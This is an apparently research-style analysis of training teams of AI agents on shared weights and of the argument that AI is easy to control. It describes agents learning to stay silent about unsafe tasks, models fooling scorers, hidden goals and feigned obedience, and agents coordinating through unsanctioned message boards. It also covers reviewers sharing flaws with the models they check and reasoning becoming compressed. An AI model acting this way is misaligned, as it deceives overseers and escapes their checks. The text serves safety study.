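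Adding a reward for reporting may not be enough to make agents report once a team has learned to stay silent. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, studied a team reward that gives credit for completed tasks, including unsafe ones, and subtracts fines when audits catch agents that stayed silent. Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task worth 1, and the expected fines for silence total 1.5. If all four stay silent, the team gets −0.5, and if all report, it gets 0. But if only one agent reports, the task stops, so the team loses the 1 and avoids only that agent's share of the fines, 0.375.

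If the four agents share a policy and each stays silent with probability $p$, the expected reward and its slope are

$$J(p)=p^4-1.5p,\qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=4p^3-1.5$$

The slope is positive whenever $p$ is above about 0.72, so training that starts there moves the team toward silence, although reporting is the better policy. The symmetric optima of Emmons and colleagues arise for the same reason. The gradient adds up the effects of each agent changing alone, but all four would have to change together to reach the better policy.

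Casheekar and Tangirala experimented with small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. They counted a run as successful if the team stopped nearly all unsafe tasks and still completed at least 90 percent of the legitimate ones. A fully shared network succeeded in none of 48 runs when its agents chose independently, but in all 48 when one random draw decided for all of them. The shared draw let the agents switch to reporting together, though it also changed how the network explored and learned.

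Avalon-M1-Mini's training had no fines for silence, so this game doesn't explain why its reporting fell. The game is more relevant to Zarov and colleagues' next planned experiment, which would reward agents for reporting to people outside the organisation. In the four-agent example, the same fines lead to universal reporting if each agent still reports at least 28 percent of the time when the fines begin, and to silence if they report less often than that.

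## What the gradient can change and what it cannot

Zarov and colleagues' plan to reward reporting assumes that more training can restore a behaviour that a team has lost. A well-known argument supports this assumption for a single model. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents have over a child, because developers can adjust the network directly. The argument applies to an agent team only to the extent that the team's behaviour comes from its weights.

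### The argument for optimism

Applied to a team that runs on a shared policy, the argument goes as follows:

1. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributes to behaviour in training.
2. Adjusting the weights controls a system better than rewarding or punishing it from outside.
3. A team's behaviour comes from its trained weights.
4. Developers can therefore shape a team as well as they can shape a single model.

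The first two steps come from Belrose and Pope. They imagined having the same access to a human brain. An algorithm could then calculate which synaptic changes would produce a desired behaviour, whereas parents can only offer examples, rewards and punishments, which sometimes have the opposite effect. They also argued that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because training could reuse the plan's circuitry for something that improves performance.

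Belrose and Pope called AI systems "white boxes". Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, took this to mean that researchers could understand a network by inspecting it, and he objected that having the weights is very different from knowing what goes on inside. Pope replied that the claim was about optimization and had almost nothing to do with understanding, so it held even if the person running the optimizer had no idea how the system worked. If he is right, developers could correct a shared policy without tracing how nine copies arrived at a decision over millions of tokens.

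Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggested dropping the term and stating two facts that both sides could accept. Explaining why a language model wrote one word and not another might take decades, but developers can read all of its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights. Byrnes thought neither fact was enough by itself to justify optimism or pessimism. He also argued that Pope and Belrose's essay relied on properties of current language models and wouldn't apply to AI trained in a substantially different way.

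In practice, gradient descent does not always adjust every weight. Avalon-M1-Mini contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Zarov and colleagues froze the router during reinforcement learning. The choice of experts could still change, because the router's input depended on weights that training did adjust. A frozen part of a network may therefore behave differently after training, though the optimizer has less direct control over it.

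Reinforcement learning also blurs the contrast between adjusting weights and giving rewards. A policy gradient uses the exact derivative of each token's probability, so the trainer knows how to make a token more likely. But the trainer has no derivative of the reward with respect to the token, so it has to learn by trial and error whether the token should become more likely. In a team, the token's effect on the reward also depends on what the other copies do with the text, which the trainer can't differentiate through either.

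### Sampled messages

Suppose a planner writes message $m$ in context $c$, and let $Q(m)$ be the team's average reward after that message. With the other roles held fixed, and $\theta$ standing for the planner's copy of the weights, the planner's part of the objective and its gradient are

$$J=\sum_m\pi_\theta(m\mid c)\,Q(m),\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_m Q(m)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(m\mid c)$$

The gradient contains the derivative of the planner's probabilities but no derivative of $Q$ with respect to the message, because the model samples words from a fixed vocabulary and a word can't change by a tiny amount. The planner learns about a message only from the rewards of episodes in which it wrote that message or a similar one.

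When a channel carries real numbers, by contrast, the gradient can show which way to change the message. Suppose a worker needs the value 3, the planner sends $h=1$, and the loss is $(h-3)^2$. The derivative is $2(h-3)=-4$, so a single episode shows that the planner should send a larger number. If the planner instead picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and learns only whether the team succeeded, a failure after sending 1 shows that 1 was a poor choice, but not which of the other nine would have been better.

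Foerster and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In one of their methods, small neural networks sent each other real numbers during training, so derivatives could pass from the receiver back into the sender. The researchers converted the numbers into discrete messages after training. Agents using this method generally learned better than agents that had to discover useful discrete messages from rewards alone.

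More recent work has built such channels between language models. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache, its internal record of the text it has read, into a form a second model can use. Gradients passed back through the second model to this network. Both language models stayed frozen, so training changed the channel but not what the first model computed.

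Sampling slows learning, but it doesn't put messages beyond the reach of training. The gradient derived earlier is correct for the sender's tokens, and Avalon-M1-Mini learned new ways of using its message board from a team reward alone. The difficulty is with messages that the model hardly ever writes. If a useful warning has a probability of 0.001 in each episode, a group of 16 episodes contains at least one with probability

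$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

In the other 98 percent of groups, the update has no example of the warning to reinforce. Developers can get around this by showing the model examples of the warning before reinforcement learning starts.

Text also has an advantage over hidden states because people can read it. Zarov and colleagues could count peer reviews and offers of help because the agents wrote them in words. A channel that carries derivatives would give the optimizer finer control over communication but leave overseers with less to read.

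### Tools, files and the number of agents

The gradient adjusts only the weights, but a team's behaviour also depends on the harness, including its tools, stored files and limits. The changes that Mo and colleagues made by hand showed that a developer has to improve these parts directly.

The same harness can help one model and hinder another. Avalon-M1-Mini usually did better as an organisation than alone. Zarov and colleagues also ran another developer's model, Inkling Small, in the same harness, and its eight-hire organisation did worse than the model alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Behaviour in a team thus depends on how well the weights suit the harness, and a developer who changes the harness after training may lose some of the gains from training.

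When an agent's context in Avalon-M1 reaches 114,688 tokens, the harness replaces the older part with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens and keeps the most recent text word for word. If the summary leaves out a warning from a teammate, the warning will probably stop influencing the agent, although the agent can still look up its full history. Training can make the model better at consulting that history, but it cannot change the threshold or the maximum summary length, which people set.

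Many failures of earlier agent teams also involved parts of the system that have no weights. Zarov and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that sorted failures from more than 1,600 transcripts into fourteen types, in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Better weights might help agents work around some design flaws, but a developer could often fix the design directly.

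This limit on gradients also has some advantages for control. A harness is ordinary software, which Byrnes used as his example of something that its engineers can explain. A harness can also enforce rules absolutely. In Avalon-M1, the harness blocks any attempt to hire more specialists than the budget allows, whatever the model has learned. Training the model to respect a limit would only make violations less likely.

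Stored files can carry behaviour from one agent to another without any change to the weights. If one agent saves a bad instruction in a shared archive, other agents may follow it even after a developer has corrected the model that wrote it. Luo and colleagues' training overrode what their agents had learned from feedback in memory, but a developer can't assume that training will always do so and has to test a correction with the memory in place.

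Files also affect how well researchers can run experiments. Belrose and Pope saw an advantage in being able to reset an AI's memory after each test, so that every trial starts from the same state. Byrnes replied that this fails for a system that keeps learning as it works. An agent team falls between these cases because its weights usually stay fixed while it works, but its messages, files and plans keep changing. Researchers can restore all of these inside a sandbox, but they can't undo an email sent or a purchase made outside it.

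Limited computing power is another obstacle, as Mikhail Samin pointed out in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. Belrose and Pope expected research on controlling AI to be cheap because developers can test many copies of a model. Samin noted that some proposals for very capable AI use many models that oversee one another. A developer that needs all its computing power to run one such system can't test thousands of copies of it. The developer can still test smaller teams, but the results have to carry over to the larger one.

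#### Larger teams

The number of agents can change a team's behaviour even if each agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose each copy of a model has a 0.1 percent chance of proposing a harmful shortcut during a task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ copies proposes it is

$$1-0.999^{n}$$

which is 0.9 percent for nine copies and 63 percent for 1,000. Training with nine agents would rarely produce the proposal, so it would give the model little practice at rejecting one, while a team of 1,000 would usually have to deal with it. Copies that share weights and read each other's messages aren't really independent, which could make the problem either smaller or larger.

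Coordination also changes with team size. Zarov and colleagues found that agents spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination with one specialist and 30 percent with eight, and compared these shares with two simple models. If each of $n$ agents talks to every other, and each connection takes a fraction $c$ of an agent's time, the share is $c(n-1)$. If the agents communicate through a reporting tree, it is $2c(n-1)/n$. Taking $c=0.12$ from the smaller team, the tree formula predicts 21 percent for the larger one and the all-pairs formula predicts 96 percent, so the organisations behaved much more like a tree.

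By the same formula, a tree of 100 agents would spend about 24 percent of its time on coordination. But the formula can't show that 100 agents would form a tree. Developers can train with various team sizes, as Zarov and colleagues did with teams of up to nine agents, but they still have to test any much larger team separately.

### Behaviour that the reward doesn't register

A gradient can change any behaviour that the weights produce, but the reward determines the direction of the change. Suppose an agent sometimes does something, $b$, in a context $c$, and the reward is the same on average whether it does or not. The result for baselines then applies:

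$$\mathbb E\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid c)\big]=0$$

where the average is over everything the agent might do in that context. These tokens give training no reason, on average, to make $b$ more or less likely.

The probability of $b$ can change all the same. Random differences between batches may push it up or down. It may also change as a side effect, because $b$ shares weights with behaviour that does affect the reward. For a small update $\Delta\theta$,

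$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid c)\approx \Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid c)$$

Training that makes agents more cautious about risky trades might also make them more cautious about contacting strangers, even though no reward depended on contact with strangers.

One of Zarov and colleagues' tests shows how such behaviour can drift. A crew of eight was running out of air, and six could survive only if the other two left, which meant almost certain death for those two. Training had not rewarded behaviour in this game. In all 270 runs from step 50 to step 190, enough agents left in time. The agents also became better at avoiding unnecessary deaths, which fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to between 0.03 and 0.30 from step 150 onward. But in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the agents chosen by lot refused to go, nobody replaced them, and the air ran out. Two failures are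 too few to establish a trend, but the researchers would have missed them if they had stopped testing at step 190.

The agents' reasoning also became shorter during training, with words left out, although the reward contained no general penalty for long reasoning. It's hard to say whether this was a side effect, because the deadline gave agents a reason to be brief, and brevity may have indirectly affected the reward. Either way, people who rely on the agents' written reasoning to oversee them would have to check that it remains understandable.

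#### Useful habits and hidden goals

Belrose and Pope's argument about secret plans is less reassuring when applied to safeguards. If training tends to reuse circuitry that doesn't improve performance, it could remove a harmful plan, but it could equally remove a habit of telling humans about danger when that habit never affects the reward. Avalon-M1-Mini's fall in reporting is consistent with this, though its cause is unknown.

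Samin doubted that training would remove harmful goals, because a capable system with almost any goal might score well in training so that it could pursue that goal later. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well without pushing the goal to change. A commenter on Soares's post disagreed, arguing that gradient descent tests every part of a network locally and puts it to immediate use, and that this is why networks readily forget old skills when they learn new ones.

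The disagreement is partly about whether an unrewarded goal reduces performance. If the weights behind it could do something more useful, training creates pressure to change them. If the goal hardly interferes with performance, or makes the system try harder, that pressure disappears. Training on a team reward doesn't resolve this, because a copy with a hidden goal can contribute the same work to the team as a copy that aims to help.

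#### Adding the missing reward

The natural remedy is to reward the behaviour. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo considered adding a second reward that penalizes undesirable behaviour in agents trained together. He thought this would be difficult in open-ended simulations, because their tasks may not resemble anything people care about, which makes it unclear which behaviour is undesirable. He suggested placing human instructions inside the simulation and rewarding agents for obeying them. He added that the instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing motives, so that agents couldn't earn the same reward by following those motives.

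Ngo also argued that timing matters. An agent that has gained from gathering resources during long training may have made this a core motive. If developers later train it briefly for a job in which it shouldn't hoard resources, it could give up the motive or conclude that pretending to obey will serve it better. He thought pretence more likely, since it takes only one extra inference.

A commenter replied that training on human instructions could fail in the same way, because agents might obey only to survive or gain resources. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that starting the new training early would help. He compared starting it 20 percent of the way through with starting it 99 percent of the way through.

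Starting early also helps because training can reinforce only what the model does at least occasionally. If agents still report a danger in 30 percent of episodes, nearly every group of 16 episodes will include some with reports and some without, and a new reward can favour those with reports. If they report in 1 percent of episodes, a group has only a 15 percent chance of containing a report. If they never report, every episode in the group gets the same reward for reporting, so that reward has no effect on the update. Developers would first have to bring the behaviour back with examples or new instructions.

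The training tasks must also include situations that call for the behaviour. If such a situation arises naturally once in 10,000 episodes, it would come up only once or twice per step even at Avalon-M1's largest batch, about 14,400 episodes. Developers therefore have to build these situations deliberately, along with a scorer that can distinguish useful reports from needless ones. Zarov and colleagues found problems in nearly all of the public training environments they used, including rewards that a model could get without doing the task. A reward for reporting could have similar flaws, such as rewarding false alarms.

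When these conditions hold, the optimists' argument is strong, as Luo and colleagues' quick correction showed. Developers can use gradients to shape unrewarded behaviour once they know which behaviour to measure, but they can't rely on the algorithm to identify behaviour they have forgotten to measure.

### Partners that training didn't include

A shared policy trains with copies of itself, so it learns what works with partners that have the same habits. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) shows why this can fail. In its example, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

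Two copies trained together will usually settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, and will then score 1.0 every time. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. If a player from the first pair plays with one from the second, and each pair picked its lever at random from the nine, they match only one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. Both players would have done better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, since it's the only one whose payoff differs from the rest.

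Hu and colleagues' method, called other-play, builds this into the objective. During training it relabels the partner's choices in ways that leave the game unchanged:

$$J_{\text{other-play}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling, such as swapping two levers with the same reward. A policy that relies on an arbitrary choice scores 0.11 on this objective, while one that chooses the distinctive lever scores 0.9. The gradient now favours behaviour that a stranger could also work out, although familiar partners could have earned 0.1 more.

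Language models may have less trouble with unfamiliar partners because they start with conventions learned from human text. Two separately trained models interpret a request in plain English in much the same way. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Yuan and colleagues' game-trained models often improved existing agent teams, but Zhao and colleagues' path-finding team nearly always failed after its two roles swapped weights. The swap is a harsher test than changing only a model's partner, because it also gave each set of weights an unfamiliar role.

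Trainers can also vary the teams. Zarov and colleagues used single agents in 20 percent of their training runs and organisations with different hiring limits in the rest, across 147 environments. This should discourage habits that work only in a team of one size. But every member was a copy of the same model, so the agents did not have to handle a teammate with different habits. A developer could put older versions or other models into some roles and keep their weights frozen. The trained copies would then learn to work with them, but training would take more episodes and the copies might score lower with familiar partners.

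No training set can include every possible partner, and agents may also form groups that no developer planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated with one another during an evaluation, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Neither Greenblatt nor Zarov and colleagues report that the agents had been trained as a team. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but agents can exchange messages without sharing a reward. The incident is therefore evidence that unplanned groups may form, but not evidence for or against training on a team reward.

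Byrnes cautioned that even if control has an easy technical solution, people may not use it, and this doubt applies to team training too. Many agent teams consist of models that their developers never trained together, and a company that connects its agents to another company's may be unable to update both sides. Gradients can change such a team only through the members that someone is able and willing to train.

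### One correction or one flaw in every role

When all roles share one set of weights, a correction in one role can help the others. If the reviewer is trained to request evidence before approving a claim, the planner may start requesting it too. With separate weights, the planner would need its own training.

How far a correction carries depends on how the two roles use the weights. Suppose the trainer takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make output $y_1$ more likely in role 1's context $c_1$. The effect on output $y_2$ in role 2's context is approximately

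$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid c_2)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid c_1)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid c_2)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the correction also improves role 2. If they are at right angles, role 2 hardly changes, and if they point in opposite directions, role 2 gets worse.

The earlier model with two weights makes this concrete. The weight $u$ affects both roles in the same way, while $v$ affects them in opposite ways. Let the score for asking for evidence be $au+bv$ in the reviewer's context and $au-bv$ in the planner's, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. A small update that raises only the reviewer's score adds an amount proportional to $a$ to $u$ and an amount proportional to $b$ to $v$. The planner's score then changes by the following fraction of the reviewer's change:

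$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

| Strength of the common weight, $a$ | Strength of the role-dependent weight, $b$ | Change in the planner for each unit of change in the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 |

Sharing every weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction made in one role will reach the others. The more differently a model has learned to treat its roles, the less developers can assume that the correction will carry over. Developers who want a correction in every role should include every role in the training episodes, or at least test every role afterwards.

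There is little direct evidence on this question. In *CompassPlay*, training only the solver also changed the proposer's tasks, but the study measured skill at coding and mathematics, not whether a safety correction had spread. Luo and colleagues' training worked for both of their agents, but the two had the same job, so it couldn't show how a rule carries over to a different job. A better test would train a rule in one role, leave the other roles' tokens out of the loss, and measure how often each role follows the rule before and after training.

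A correction may also fade if later training no longer rewards it, because updates for other tasks can overwrite it in every role. A developer could keep some of the corrective episodes in the training mix to prevent this.

The formula for corrections also applies to flaws. Zarov and colleagues compare shared weights to a gene pool, because whatever makes a specialist successful becomes available to later specialists. If the model learns to fool the scorer in one role, training reinforces that behavior in weights that all the roles use, so it may appear in other roles too.

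Shared flaws are especially harmful when one copy checks another. Suppose a solver makes an error on 10 percent of tasks, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses misses 10 percent of those errors. Only 1 percent of tasks then end with an undetected error. Now suppose the reviewer runs on the same weights, and half of the solver's errors come from a misconception that both copies have. The reviewer misses all of those and still misses 10 percent of the rest, so the share of tasks with an undetected error is

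$$0.05+0.05\times0.10=5.5\%$$

Separate models can also make the same mistakes, since developers often start from the same base model or train on similar text. Their mistakes probably overlap less the more their training differs. A developer might therefore use one model for the roles that do the work and a different model to check it, though a correction to one model won't change the other.
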